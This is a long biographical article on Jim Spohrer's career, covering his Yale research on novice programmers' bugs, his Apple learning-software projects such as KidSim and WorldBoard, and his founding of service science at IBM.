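# The career of Jim Spohrer, from novice programmers and Apple to service science and open-source AI at IBM

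## Who Jim Spohrer is, and his early research on beginners' programming errors

Jim Spohrer (James C. Spohrer, born about 1956) is an American computer scientist best known for his part in founding service science at IBM, where he worked closely with Paul Maglio. Service science is the proposed study of "service systems", which are arrangements of people, technology, organisations and information that offer value to one another. Before IBM, he built learning software at Apple. Before that, he spent seven years at Yale University, where he studied how beginners write programs and why so many of those programs are wrong. He retired from IBM in July 2021 and serves on the board of the International Society of Service Innovation Professionals (ISSIP), a professional association.

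| Years | Place | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1978 | MIT | Bachelor's degree in physics, with a minor in computer science and AI |
| 1978–1982 | Verbex, Massachusetts | Speech recognition |
| 1982–1989 | Yale | Doctorate in computer science; research on novice programmers |
| 1989 | University of Rome La Sapienza | Visiting scholar |
| 1989–1998 | Apple | Learning software and tools for making it |
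| 1999–2021 | IBM | Venture capital relations, service research, university programs, open-source AI |
| 2012 onwards | ISSIP | Board member |

These dates come from a résumé Spohrer wrote in June 2021. In other accounts, he earned his doctorate in 1988 and joined IBM in 1998. Spohrer himself cited his thesis as a 1989 Yale report.

Spohrer's first employer was Verbex, a speech-recognition company that Exxon Enterprises acquired. Its engineers took a statistical approach, while many other researchers were still trying to write the rules of speech by hand. A statistical recogniser learns from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another and how each sound tends to appear in the signal. It then searches for the most probable sequence of words given the audio. At Verbex, Spohrer worked with Peter Brown, who later helped to develop statistical machine translation at IBM. They worked on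 a practical problem with the search. The best guess about the start of a sentence can change as more speech comes in, so a simple program has to wait for the end. Their solution, partial traceback, outputs the opening words as soon as all the remaining guesses agree on them.

### Describing faulty programs

At Yale, Spohrer worked in the laboratory of Elliot Soloway, who studied how people learn to program. The practical aim was to build software that teaches. Such software needs a student model, a representation of what a learner knows and is likely to do. In *An Approach to Constructing Student Models*, Spohrer (1989) traced the weaknesses of two existing systems to their student models.

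PROUST, from Soloway's group, found bugs by comparing a student's program with a library of known correct solutions and known mistakes. The library took a long time to compile and could never be complete. GREATERP, a tutor by John Anderson and colleagues, avoided this problem by keeping students to an ideal solution and correcting them as soon as they departed from it. This limited the variety of programs the tutor had to handle, but students could not try out their own designs and find out what was wrong with them.

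Spohrer wanted a model that could use a small set of rules to produce the variety of correct and faulty programs that students write. He proposed to describe these programs first, and then to explain how students come to write them.

The tool for the first step was the goal-and-plan tree. A goal is something the program must do, and a plan is a way of doing it in code. The tree lists the goals of a task, the plans that can meet each goal, and the known bugs in each plan. Take the goal of reading numbers until the user types a special stop value. Spohrer's examples include three correct plans for it:

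- Read one number before the loop and another at the end of each pass.
- Give the variable a dummy value to get the loop started, read at the top of each pass, and check for the stop value before using the number.
- Ask the user separately, on each pass, whether there is more data.

Each plan has a typical faulty version. The student forgets the second reading, leaves out the check, or asks about more data only once.

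This kind of tree is compact because the choices multiply. If a task had five goals, each with three plans and one bug per plan, there would be six ways to handle each goal. Thirty entries would then describe all 6⁵ = 7,776 possible programs.

The Yale group filled in such trees using programs students had written in Pascal, then a common teaching language. The resulting Bug Catalogue listed several hundred bugs from more than 200 programs. It grouped them by goal and plan and recorded what was wrong with the plan, such as a part that was missing, malformed or did not belong.

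### What the 1985 and 1986 studies found

Sorting bugs by goal and plan led Spohrer, Soloway and Pope to a hypothesis about why some programs have many more bugs than others. In *Where the bugs are* (1985), they argued that bugs are concentrated where a student merges goals, using one integrated plan to achieve several of them. Suppose a program must reject negative numbers and stop at 99999. A student can write a small loop that repeats the prompt until the input is valid, inside a larger loop that checks for the stop value, or write a single loop that does both jobs. The single loop is shorter, but each of its tests must be correct for both purposes. Spohrer et al. gave the same explanation in a longer article that year, *A goal/plan analysis of buggy Pascal programs*, along with the full scheme for classifying bugs.

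*Putting it all together is hard for novice programmers*, another 1985 paper by Spohrer and Soloway, found that roughly 65% of students' bugs came from errors in merging plans, according to Lane and VanLehn's *Teaching the Tacit Knowledge of Programming to Novices with Natural Language Tutoring*. By Lane and VanLehn's account, Spohrer and Soloway looked at each student's first program that was free of syntax errors. The 65% therefore leaves out anything that went wrong before the program compiled, and includes mistakes the student may have fixed soon afterward. Spohrer and Soloway also dropped 25 of about 160 programs because the students who wrote them had added their plans one at a time to a growing program instead of writing everything at once. They took this as a sign that those students were coping with the merging problem in their own way. That seems plausible, but it also means that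 the 65% describes only students who did not work like that.

In their 1986 article *Novice mistakes*, Spohrer and Soloway examined two "folk wisdoms" among teachers: that a few types of bug account for most mistakes, and that most bugs come from misunderstanding the constructs of the language, such as what a WHILE loop does. They largely accepted the first and rejected the second. A companion study covered 101 types of bug from three programming problems and looked closely at three frequent ones. One clearly came from a misunderstood construct, one clearly did not, and the third was hard to classify. They concluded that fitting the pieces of a program together matters more than knowing what each piece means. This had consequences for teaching because textbooks of the time taught a language one construct at a time.

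Spohrer and Soloway had not surveyed teachers on how widely they held these beliefs. Thirty years later Brown and Altadmri, in *Novice Java Programming Mistakes*, asked 76 educators which mistakes were most common and compared their answers with large-scale records of students' work. The educators did not agree with one another or with the data. This supports the suspicion that such beliefs were folklore, but it provides little evidence for or against plan merging, because the comparison mostly concerned mistakes in the use of Java itself.

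### From a list of bugs to an account of how they arise

A catalogue of students' mistakes doesn't explain how they come to make them. Some of the best evidence on that came from elsewhere at Yale. For *Focus and learning in program design*, Robert Rist asked beginners in a Pascal course to think aloud while they wrote programs. Eight students started and seven stayed, and they produced 30 programs and about 50 hours of recordings.

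The beginners picked one goal, worked out some code for it, and paid almost no attention to the rest. They did not design a program from the top down.

One of Rist's tasks was an electricity bill: 9 cents a unit for the first 350 units, then 5 cents for the next 275. At one stage a typical student had realised that the cheaper rate applies only to units above 350, and wrote

cost = (units − 350) × 0.05 + units × 0.09

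The new part is right, but the student had not applied the same insight to the old part, which still charges 9 cents for every unit. A customer who uses 400 units should pay $34.00, but this formula gives $38.50.

The same narrow focus appeared with loops. Students wrote the loop, considered reading the data finished, and went on to other goals. They discovered only when they ran the program that the stop value, 99999, had been included in the data. Rist's observations fit the merging account well, since pieces written separately are likely to conflict when combined. But the sample was small, and the support is not fully independent because Rist used the Yale catalogue to identify the plans.

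Spohrer's own answer to the question was MARCEL, a program that simulates a student writing Pascal. MARCEL was the subject of his doctoral thesis, and *Simulating Student Programmers* (Spohrer and Soloway, 1989) presented it to AI researchers. Spohrer and Soloway also worked from recordings of students thinking aloud. MARCEL drafts an answer, checks it and fixes the faults it finds, a design called generate-test-and-debug.

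In the generate phase, the simulated student writes code for the goals of the task. Some of the code comes from programming knowledge the student already has. The student translates the rest from everyday knowledge, which often causes trouble. For example, many people can average a list of numbers by hand but struggle to write a program that does it.

In the test phase, the student looks for problems by mentally running through the draft and comparing it with what the program should do, or by checking for specific common bugs. Spohrer called a problem that the student notices an "impasse", a term he borrowed from an earlier theory of children's subtraction errors, where it meant getting stuck for lack of knowledge. He acknowledged that an impasse in MARCEL is closer to a violated expectation, but he kept the term because in both theories trying to get past an impasse can create a bug.

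In the debug phase, the student applies a repair, an edit meant to remove the impasse.

To define the impasses, Spohrer treated a program as a chain of producers and consumers. A step that reads a number produces a value, and a step that adds it to a total consumes that value. Six things can then go wrong:

- **Not produced:** a step uses a value that does not exist yet.
- **Bad next goal:** the next step is not the one the student expected.
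- **Double use:** a step uses the same value twice.
- **Bad source:** a value comes from somewhere other than the user.
- **Over-write:** the program destroys a value before using it.
- **Bad kind:** a value is wrong for the case, as when an invalid number reaches the calculation.

Each impasse has two to six possible repairs, all of them simple edits (insert, delete, move, change or duplicate). "Not produced" has six. The student can insert the missing producer, move an existing producer to just before the consumer, or put a copy of it there. The student can also move the consumer to after the producer, delete the consumer or, if the consumer is a test, make it test a different variable. Little of this is specific to programming. Spohrer gave the example of a power company whose coal contains impurities (a bad kind). The company can remove them before burning the coal or scrub the smoke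 afterwards.

### One draft, several programs

The 1989 paper works through the loop that reads numbers until a stop value. Many students began from the same thought: read, calculate, print, with a loop around it. Spohrer left the calculation open, so let it be a running total that starts at zero:

```
while x <> 99999 do
    read x
    add x to total
    print total
```

The fault is in the first line, where the program tests x before it has read anything into x. One student noticed this while thinking aloud, saying "the variable is not gonna have any value yet". This is a "not produced" impasse, and what happens next depends on how the student repairs it.

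The table follows two of the routes in Spohrer's tree. Each output is for a user who types 4, 6 and 99999. Rows 2 and 4 show alternative repairs to the first draft, and each of the other rows shows a repair to the program in the row above it.

| | Program | Totals printed | Impasse the student may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First draft | Unpredictable | Not produced |
| 2 | Move the reading above the loop | 4, 8, 12 and so on for ever | Bad next goal |
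| 3 | Add a second reading at the end of the loop | 4, 10 | None: correct |
| 4 | Keep the reading in the loop and put a copy above it | 6, then 100,005 | Over-write |
| 5 | Replace the upper reading with a dummy value | 4, 10, 100,009 | Bad kind |
| 6 | Check for 99999 before adding | 4, 10, 10 | Bad next goal |
| 7 | Put the printing under the same check | 4, 10 | None: correct |

In row 2 the program reads the 4 once and adds it again on every pass. In row 4 it reads the 4, then overwrites it with the 6. Row 5, the missing-check program, adds the stop value to the data and produces a sum of 100,009 instead of 10. A student who notices the error will go on to rows 6 and 7 and end up with a correct program, though a different one from row 3, while one who doesn't will hand in row 5.

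In a third route, the student makes the loop test a separate variable that records whether there is more data. That variable also has no value at first, so the student adds a question to the user above the loop. The program then asks only once and uses the same answer on every pass (double use). The student fixes this by copying the question to the end of the loop.

This second tree includes all six programs that illustrate the goal-and-plan tree, three correct and three faulty. Instead of only listing them, as the first tree does, it shows how each can be derived from one draft with a few edits. On this account, the same process can produce a correct program or a faulty one, depending on which repair the student picks and when the student stops finding problems.

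The recordings contained an impasse and a repair about once every two and a half minutes, so Spohrer was clearly modelling something that students do. But his evidence for the individual rules was short excerpts from the recordings, and he gave no figure for how many student programs MARCEL could reproduce, arguing that programs vary far more than answers to subtraction problems. The excerpts had also guided him in writing the rules, so finding the familiar programs in the tree is a weaker test than predicting new ones would have been. Rules this flexible might also generate many programs that no student ever writes, which cannot be checked without a count. Spohrer named three questions that he could answer only provisionally: where the first draft comes from, why some students notice an impasse and others miss it, and why two students repair the same impasse differently.

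He also conceded that his main practical claim, that such a model leads to better teaching software, would lack convincing support until someone built the software. His long-term plan was to move from data to models to applications, and by 1989 he had reached models. The software he had in mind would teach students to spot the six impasses and let them explore alternative programs through the tree of repairs.

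In the same year he and Soloway edited *Studying the Novice Programmer*, a collection of research on how beginners learn to program. It reprinted the 1985 goal-and-plan analysis, which later researchers often cite from the book.

### Later tests and simulated students

Other researchers did build teaching software around goals and plans. Mark Guzdial, Soloway and colleagues described one such system, the GPCeditor, in 1998. Students named their goals and plans, then joined the plans with explicit operations, such as placing one after another or nesting one inside another. According to Lane and VanLehn's summary, weaker students wrote good working programs with it and carried the techniques over to an ordinary programming environment, while stronger students disliked the restrictions.

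Lane and VanLehn ran a more direct test of whether teaching can reduce merging errors. In spring 2004 they randomly assigned 30 volunteers from introductory courses at the University of Pittsburgh to two groups, and 25 finished. One group prepared for its assignments in typed conversation with ProPl, a tutoring program that repeatedly prompted students to say what they should do next and how. The other group read the same content. On a final project done without help, the tutored students lost 0.07 points to merging errors per opportunity to make one, compared with 0.61 for the readers (p = 0.026). Lane and VanLehn report an effect size of 2.3, which looks like a mistake, because the formula they name gives about 0.7 when applied to their own means and standard deviation.

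Even 0.7 would be a respectable effect. However, the tutored students also spent longer in each session (38 minutes against 25), and their finished programs did not score significantly better. They were also no better at breaking a problem into goals on a written test. Merging looks like a separate skill that practice can improve, as one would expect from Spohrer and Soloway's account. The experiment was not designed to measure how large a share of beginners' bugs it explains.

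Researchers have returned to simulating students, now with large language models. Developers of teaching software need realistic student work for testing, and privacy rules make real records hard to obtain. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students’ Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, argue that a generated error has to be wrong in the way a real student's error would be. MARCEL had the same aim, but Spohrer wrote its rules by hand from what students said. Every simulated mistake therefore came with an explanation, though the rules covered only a narrow range of tasks. A language model can attempt almost any exercise, but it tends to write correct code, and its plausible mistakes don't come with a theory of why a student would make them. The newer work shares MARCEL's problem more than its method, so it is hard to call it a continuation.

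## Learning software at Apple, 1989 to 1998

Spohrer joined Apple's research arm, the Advanced Technology Group (ATG), in 1989. He had a model of how students make mistakes, but it had not yet led to teaching software. Its education researchers ran trial classrooms full of computers, studied multimedia teaching and, under the computer scientist Alan Kay, designed programming systems for children. Spohrer worked on authoring tools, which are programs for making teaching software.

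In *The Authoring Tools Thread* (1998), Spohrer recalled starting as technical lead on MrFixit, a simulation for training aircraft mechanics. It modelled the compressed-air system of a Boeing 737-100, with more than 300 components and over three dozen possible faults. In 1991 he started a group of about a dozen researchers to work on end-user programming, which lets non-programmers create or change software behaviour. By 1994 the group had grown into a larger programme, which he managed. Apple also gave him the senior technical title of Distinguished Engineer, Scientist and Technologist, in 1994 according to Spohrer (2020) in *Dossier*, or in 1995 according to his résumé.

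Educational software was expensive partly because the people who knew the subject could not program. Spohrer planned for programmers to build one powerful kit for making tools, then use it to make many small authoring tools, each for a single kind of job. Teachers and other non-programmers would use those tools to make the lessons.

He tried this out on MrFixit. He and two colleagues built three small tools: one for drawing components, one for connecting them and one for laying out the steps of a diagnosis. Each took about two weeks. A non-programmer then used them to build a lesson like MrFixit in just under two days. Spohrer estimated that a skilled programmer would need one to two months. But building the tools and the lesson took just over six weeks in total, so the approach saves time only if people reuse the tools. The test was also favourable because the toolmakers already knew what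 the finished lesson looked like.

The kit became SK8, designed chiefly by Ruben Kleiman. Researchers built more than a hundred tools or first prototypes in it.

### KidSim: programming with pictures

David Canfield Smith and Allen Cypher created KidSim, short for "Kids' Simulations". Spohrer, who ran the group, shared the patent and the main article with them. Smith, Cypher and Spohrer (1994) guessed in *KidSim* that fewer than 10% of children who learn to program carry on after the class ends, though they knew of no published figures. Soloway, Spohrer's colleague from Yale, put the figure below 1%.

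They concluded that a better programming language would not help, because the obstacle was having to learn a language at all. They thought programming should feel like editing a picture, since most people could already use a drawing program or a word processor.

A KidSim world is a grid of squares with characters on it and a clock that advances in ticks. The child programs a character by making a graphical rewrite rule, a pair of pictures showing a small area of the grid before and after a change. The child makes the second picture by dragging things around while KidSim records the moves, a technique called programming by demonstration. The recording specifies how to get from the first picture to the second, which the pictures alone do not, and the pictures make the rule easier to read than a recording alone.

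The 1994 article works through a monkey that learns to jump over a rock:

1. The child puts the monkey on the square to the left of a rock. KidSim allows a new rule only for a situation that exists on the grid.
2. The child drags the border of a "spotlight" around the squares that matter. KidSim copies them into two identical pictures.
3. In the second picture, the child drags the monkey to the square above the rock and then to the square on its right.
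4. The child clicks the rock in the first picture and chooses what the rule should cover: this rock, any grey rock, any rock or any object.
5. To keep the monkey off tall rocks, the child adds a test. The monkey's height is 60, so the child drags it into an on-screen calculator, multiplies by 2 and drags the answer, 120, into the test. This rock's height is 70, so it passes.
6. The child closes the editor, and KidSim puts the rule at the top of the monkey's list.

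The smallest spotlight that holds the whole jump is three squares wide and two high. With M for the monkey, R for the rock and dots for empty squares, the rule is:

```
before      after
. . .       . . .
M R .       . R M
```

On each tick, KidSim checks the monkey's rules from the top of the list and runs the first one that matches. Squares shown empty in a rule must also be empty in the simulation, so a bird in any of the three upper squares would stop this rule from running, even in the left-hand one, which the monkey never enters.

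Before they had a working prototype, Smith and colleagues tested the idea with 30 ten-year-olds, who wrote rules on sticky notes and acted them out. None had trouble. The designers did not call this a formal test, and they admitted that the order of rules mattered and was often hard to get right.

### What children understood

Gilmore, Pheasey and colleagues studied 56 children at the University of Nottingham in *Learning graphical programming* (1995). Their detailed results cover about 32 children from two classes at a local school, one aged 11 to 12 and the other 13 to 14. These children worked in twos and threes for about six hours. The children loved the prototype, but it was slow and crashed often, and some rebuilt the same large world two or three times after losing it.

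The children were much less clear about what a rule was. In set exercises, their spotlights covered 5.5 squares on average and their rules had 1.1 steps. In their own worlds, the averages were 36 squares and 3.1 steps. Roughly 40% of the squares were unnecessary in both cases, and each unnecessary square made the rule less likely to match anything again. Gilmore and colleagues concluded that many children were making cartoons and treating each rule as a scene. When a rule ran in an unexpected place, children often complained, "But we didn't write that rule for there." They usually threw the rule away and wrote it again, whereas the students in Spohrer's Yale recordings had repaired their faulty drafts.

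In *Degrees of Comprehension* (1997), Rader, Brand and Lewis followed two American classes for a year, one in grades 2 and 3 (roughly ages 7 to 9) and one in grades 4 and 5 (roughly 9 to 11). The children used KidSim for about 45 minutes a week, first to make any world they liked and then to model something from their science lessons. The researchers gave the children only a minimal demonstration, because the aim was to teach science and KidSim seemed easy enough to pick up. At the end of the year, 20 children from each class answered questions about very small programs.

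| Task | Grades 2–3 | Grades 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Say what one "move right" rule does | 56% | 90% |
| Predict the movement of a raindrop with only that rule | 20% | 60% |
| Predict the movement of a raindrop with "move down" above "move right" | 30% | 5% |
| Get the lower of those two rules to run | 5% | 15% |
| Predict that a rule drawn for a smiling face will not move a sleepy one | 11% | 15% |
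| Get the sleepy face to move | 35% | 80% |
| Explain why a raindrop that reaches a rock turns sideways | 10% | 50% |

With 20 children in a group, a score of 50% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 27% to 73%, so the smaller differences mean little. But most children wrongly predicted what the drop would do with two rules. They expected some mixture, such as taking turns, whereas the drop only moves down because the top rule always matches first. The younger class may have done better simply because they expected raindrops to fall.

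Most of the older children could read a rule, but almost none could say what two rules would do together. Spohrer and Soloway had seen the same difficulty at Yale. KidSim removed the punctuation and keywords, but children still had to work out how rules combined. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had properly taught these children how KidSim chooses between rules.

Smith, Cypher and two other developers rebuilt KidSim as Cocoa, which Apple released as a free download in October 1996. Children could put Cocoa worlds on web pages. Smith and Cypher say that they founded Stagecast Software with others in 1997 and that the program became Stagecast Creator.

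Smith and colleagues described KidSim as the first general programming environment to combine rewrite rules with demonstration. But according to an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, AgentSheets, a University of Colorado system, had already combined them in 1991. The article also reports that such rules let children make simple animations quickly but were too weak for realistic simulations.

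### Learner-centred education

KidSim let children choose their own projects, which was close to what Spohrer was recommending for education generally. He wrote *Learner-centered education* with Don Norman, a cognitive scientist who was by then Apple's vice president of advanced technology. Norman was known for arguing that designers should start from the needs of users, and Norman and Spohrer (1996) applied that principle to teaching, arguing that a course should start from the learner's needs, skills and interests. They wanted students to work on realistic problems that mattered to them and to learn facts and methods as the problems required, with a teacher to guide them. They proposed judging such teaching by whether it engages students, whether they learn from it and whether schools can sustain it.

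A serious objection is that students who follow their own interests can avoid what they need to learn. Rader and colleagues saw that when children making imaginary worlds could not program something, they did something else. Science models left less room for that, and 6 of the 17 made by the younger class contained no rules. One fifth-grader explained the origin of life to his class in detail, but his model jumped from clouds of chemicals to slugs, and he was reluctant to change it once it ran. The Nottingham results also support the objection, since the children were engaged but often unaware of how little they understood.

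This is stronger evidence against leaving children alone with software than against the views of Norman and Spohrer, who still gave the teacher a role. Rader and colleagues did not compare the children with a class that received fuller instruction. The following year they introduced a structured set of challenges and called the early results encouraging, which suggests that children can work on their own projects and also receive some direct teaching.

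### The East/West Consortium

Spohrer's largest project at Apple extended the authoring-tools plan beyond the company. After the Cold War, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was funding products with both military and civilian uses, and cheaper training software qualified. Apple led a joint bid with universities on both sides of the country and two textbook publishers. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) administered the programme, and Grantome, a database of research grants, lists its award as $6,150,000 for September 1994 to June 1998. Spohrer was principal investigator.

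| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Apple | Core technology and tools for simulation-based learning |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Tool for making cognitive tutors |
| University of Massachusetts at Amherst | Tool for making knowledge-based tutors |
| Stanford Medical School | Tool for making multimedia training |
| University of Colorado at Boulder | Tool for making simulations with built-in criticism of the user's work |
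| Houghton Mifflin and PWS Publishing | Teaching material in algebra and real-world problem solving |

John Anderson led Carnegie Mellon's part of the consortium. While at Yale, Spohrer had criticised Anderson's programming tutor as too restrictive. The consortium assumed that no single kind of learning software suits every situation, and it took no side in that argument.

The partners planned to rebuild the university tools in SK8 and publish the results on CD-ROM using ScriptX, a multimedia system from Kaleida, a joint venture of Apple and IBM. *Educational Authoring Tools and the Educational Object Economy* (Spohrer, Sumner and Buckingham Shum, 1998) explains why they had to abandon this plan. By March 1996, ScriptX was too slow for ordinary school computers, the web was overtaking CD-ROMs, and programmers were adopting Java, a language whose programs run on many kinds of machine. SK8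 itself needed at least 25 megabytes of memory to run comfortably and never became a finished product. Spohrer included "complexity kills" among the lessons he drew in 1998.

Spohrer also learned that ease of use mattered less than he had expected. A class of children all learned to use Cocoa, but six months later only a handful were building worlds, using other children's ideas as well as their own. No one studied this formally, but Spohrer and his colleagues concluded that most people with good ideas for teaching software will never build it, however easy the tools are, and will prefer to make suggestions to the few who do.

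### The Educational Object Economy

The second phase of the project, which began in December 1996, was designed around that conclusion. Apple launched the Educational Object Economy (EOE) in June 1997 with the consortium's help. It was a website where teachers and developers could find, discuss and reuse small teaching programs written in Java. Authors could search it before building anything, to avoid duplicating work. At the consortium's quarterly meetings, members had kept finding that two people had built nearly identical components. Teachers could also use the site to suggest improvements, and programmers could make them where the source code was available.

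Squeak, a compact programming system, was also a successful example to copy. ATG researchers had released it on the web with its source code, and volunteers adapted it to four other kinds of computer in five weeks. Spohrer and colleagues describe a similar case, in which they had first asked for several hundred thousand dollars to have an authoring tool adapted and been refused.

The EOE became the largest directory of educational Java programs on the web, and others began setting up their own versions, including one for materials science at the University of Michigan. But by October 1998, users had suggested improvements to only a small fraction of the programs and had reused or combined only a few. Spohrer and colleagues wrote that the site had "not yet reached critical mass".

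Collecting programs was evidently easier than reusing them. Source code was available for only about a quarter of the programs. Royston Sellman and Alex Repenning noted in the published reviews that even when the code is available, a component rarely fits a new purpose exactly, so someone has to adapt it. A teacher with an almost suitable algebra program was in a much weaker position to do that than the Squeak volunteers, who were expert programmers improving a tool they wanted for themselves.

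There was also little reward for doing the work. Henry Lieberman, another reviewer, objected that "economy" was the wrong word for a system that had no way to charge. Spohrer and colleagues replied that one aim was to stimulate the search for business models, which largely concedes the point. Spohrer had already written that it is harder to fit a tool to a community than to a task. The EOE continued under a non-profit foundation, which Spohrer listed as his address by October 1998.

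### WorldBoard

Spohrer's last major idea at Apple began on a hike near Mount Shasta in California in the summer of 1996, which he describes in *WorldBoard*. He wanted to know the name of a plant beside the trail. He could photograph it and search the web for a similar picture, but the next hiker would have to repeat the search, so he wanted to leave the answer at the spot.

WorldBoard was a proposal to let people attach information to any place on the planet. It would divide space into one-metre cubes, and people could post a web page on any of a cube's six faces. A request to the server would give longitude, latitude, elevation, face and channel. Channels, some protected by passwords, would let different groups attach different information to the same place.

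He developed the idea in "Information in places", an article published in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1999, after he had left Apple. Khare (2000), in *geolocator URLs*, reposted it in full. The article sets out four stages:

- **Servers** that link web pages to places, usable from any desktop computer.
- **Mobile devices** that detect where they are and fetch the right pages.
- **Glasses** that make the information appear fixed in the real scene.
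- **Services** that design and archive such information for schools, tourism and industry.

The NSF grant paid for prototypes of some parts. Students at Indiana University made mock-ups from 1997. *Worldboard* (Kirkley, Dietz and Borland, 1999) presented a version that used web servers and mobile computers.

The hardest problem was knowing where the user was. Satellite positioning was accurate to between 20 and 100 metres in most outdoor settings, far too coarse for one-metre cubes. Spohrer expected inertial sensors to become the best solution eventually. These measure acceleration and add it up over time to get speed, then add up speed to get position, so they need no outside signal. But a constant error *a* in acceleration produces a position error of ½*at*² after time *t*. An error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, would put the position off by 6.5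 kilometres after an hour.

Much of the first two stages is now ordinary. Online maps attach photographs and reviews to places, and phones combine positioning, a camera and a wireless connection. Augmented-reality systems, which overlay digital images on a view of the real world, have realised part of the third. *Pokémon Go* (2016) placed game characters in the camera's view of real streets. In 2019 Google Maps added walking arrows to the camera view, much like the virtual red carpet to an airport gate that Spohrer imagined in his 1999 article. In 2022 Google released a tool for fixing digital objects to a latitude, longitude and altitude. It finds the phone's position largely by matching the camera image against Street View photographs, whereas Spohrer had expected inertial sensors to do this.

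The single public system has not appeared. Companies keep separate layers of information, and a note left in one app generally cannot be seen in another. A hiker can now identify the plant by photographing it with an app, which is close to the picture search that Spohrer first considered and put aside.

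## Service science and university programs at IBM, 1998 to 2016

At IBM, Spohrer first managed a user-experience group in San Jose, California, where he continued to work on attaching information to places. In 1999 he became chief technology officer of a new group that dealt with venture capitalists. The group looked for arrangements that would suit both the start-ups these investors backed and IBM's services business, which advised other organisations and ran computer systems for them.

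### Why IBM started a service research group

In 2002 Paul Maglio, a cognitive scientist at IBM's Almaden Research Center in San Jose, came back from a conference in Hawaii, proposed a "Human Sciences" group, and asked Spohrer to lead it. In his 2020 dossier, Spohrer recalls advising Maglio to call it Service Research instead and align it with IBM's services business.

That year IBM's services revenue overtook its hardware and software revenue combined, and the company bought the consulting arm of PricewaterhouseCoopers. In *The Emergence of Service Science*, Spohrer and Maglio (2008) reported that by 2007 services brought in $54 billion of IBM's $99 billion revenue, and admitted that IBM Research had little experience of innovation in services.

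Services were also much less profitable than software at IBM, with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) of 27%, compared with 85% for software. Spohrer and Maglio calculated that doubling productivity would raise the services margin above 60%. Work billed at $100 cost $73, so halving the cost would leave a margin of 63.5%. But this assumes that the entire cost is halved and that clients still pay $100. Competitors who made the same improvement would probably cut their prices, and IBM would then keep only part of the gain.

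The group opened in December 2002 with seven people, according to a short history by Spohrer and Motahari-Nezhad, and had 26 about two years later, according to the trade magazine CIO. Spohrer and Maglio hired anthropologists, psychologists and industrial engineers as well as computer scientists. The lab had people with PhDs in nearly a dozen fields, and everyone had to be trained a little in everyone else's subject. This was one reason a single discipline appealed to Spohrer and Maglio.

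Thousands of IBM consultants used the group's tool for breaking a client's business into components. Other tools helped staff price large contracts and analyse help-desk records. Service research spread to other IBM laboratories, until more than a tenth of the company's 3,000 researchers identified with it.

### The case for a new discipline

In 2004 Henry Chesbrough, a business professor at Berkeley, asked Spohrer whether he knew how IBM had helped to start computer science. IBM had set up a computing laboratory at Columbia University in 1945, which taught its first course the following year. Chesbrough and Spohrer thought that companies and universities could do something similar for services, and they made the case in *A research manifesto for services science* (2006). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

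1. Services make up nearly 80% of economic activity in advanced economies, so further rises in living standards depend on improving them.
2. Farming and manufacturing became more productive through decades of organised research, with universities at the centre. Services have no comparable research community. Marketing, engineering and computing departments each study a part, and funding agencies do not recognise the whole.
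3. Different services have enough in common to study together. In particular, the provider and the customer each need knowledge that the other has. A consultant doesn't know the client's business, and the client doesn't know what the consultant's technology can do. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but find it hard to write down.
4. Information technology now lets organisations record more of this knowledge, separate it from particular products and people, and use it again elsewhere.
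5. Universities, companies and governments have created disciplines together before, as they did with computer science and with chemistry in nineteenth-century Germany.

The first premise is the easiest to accept, though Spohrer and Maglio overstated the historical comparison. The share of Americans working on farms fell from about 90% in 1800 to under 3%, which they described as a "millionfold" rise in productivity, but those shares imply a factor of about 30.

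The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the most open to doubt. Chesbrough and Spohrer explained that US government statisticians in the 1930s used "services" for whatever was left after agriculture and manufacturing. A leftover category can be enormous without having common principles. Consulting fits their description well, but a haircut needs much less exchange of knowledge. The historical examples do not settle the matter either, since Chesbrough and Spohrer acknowledged that most attempts to start a discipline fail.

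*Steps toward a science of service systems* (2007), which Spohrer wrote with Maglio and two IBM colleagues, John Bailey and Daniel Gruhl, addressed this weakness by proposing a common object of study, the service system. They described a service system as people and technology that work together to produce value and adjust as the value of their knowledge changes. A science would explain how these systems form, work and improve in any industry.

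### What counts as service

Spohrer and Maglio listed nine published definitions of service. Some of the older ones defined services as intangible, or as used by customers at the moment of production. In a later talk, *Service in the humanity-centered AI era* (2023), Spohrer used a broader definition, in which service is the application of resources, such as knowledge, for the benefit of another.

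This comes from service-dominant logic, the view of marketing scholars Stephen Vargo and Robert Lusch that all economic exchange is fundamentally an exchange of service. Lusch visited Almaden in 2004 and slid a copy of their new article across the table during a meeting. Spohrer read it while the discussion went on. He thought it was "100x better" than the paper he and Maglio had been writing.

Vargo and Lusch argued that people fundamentally exchange knowledge and skill, and that a product is one way of delivering them. A drill, for example, delivers an engineer's knowledge to someone who needs a hole. It has value only when that person uses it, so the manufacturer can offer value but needs the customer to help create it. Vargo and Lusch called this value co-creation. In the more familiar view, the manufacturer puts value into a product and the customer uses it up.

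Service-dominant logic gave Spohrer a way to define service without treating it as a leftover category, and it included the customer in the system being studied. Lusch, Vargo and Wessels (2008) argued that service science needed a foundation in market exchange, where people interact and learn while technology changes.

A service system combines people, technology, organisations and information in a mix that changes over time, and offers of mutual value connect it to other service systems. The information includes prices, laws and ways of measuring the work. One service system can contain others. The smallest is a person, and larger ones include hospitals, cities and whole economies. *The Service System is the Basic Abstraction of Service Science*, by Spohrer, Vargo and colleagues, compared the concept with mass and energy in the industrial revolution and the bit in computing. The comparison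 is ambitious because mass and bits are easy to measure, whereas Maglio, Spohrer and their colleagues had acknowledged in 2006 that they did not yet know how best to measure the work in a service system.

### An outsourcing contract and a launderette

Suppose a hospital pays an IT company to run its computers. This is service because the company applies its equipment and expertise for the hospital's benefit. The hospital and the company are both service systems, and the contract sets out the offer connecting them. Some of the hospital's technicians may move to the company's payroll, which changes both systems.

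The hospital also has to train its nurses to use a new records system, or it will get little benefit even if the computers never fail. Spohrer and Maglio stressed this shared responsibility and pointed out that each side needs a way to check that the other is doing its part. A contract that measures only whether the computers are running would leave out the hospital's part. This is a useful result, though experienced contract managers might well have reached it without the theory.

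A washing machine in a launderette is a harder case because the owner may be at home while the customer loads the clothes and presses the button. On Spohrer's definition, the owner still provides service by making the machine available, and the machine is a resource. The parties are the customer and the owner, who can make promises and answer for them. If the machine ruins a shirt, the customer complains to the owner.

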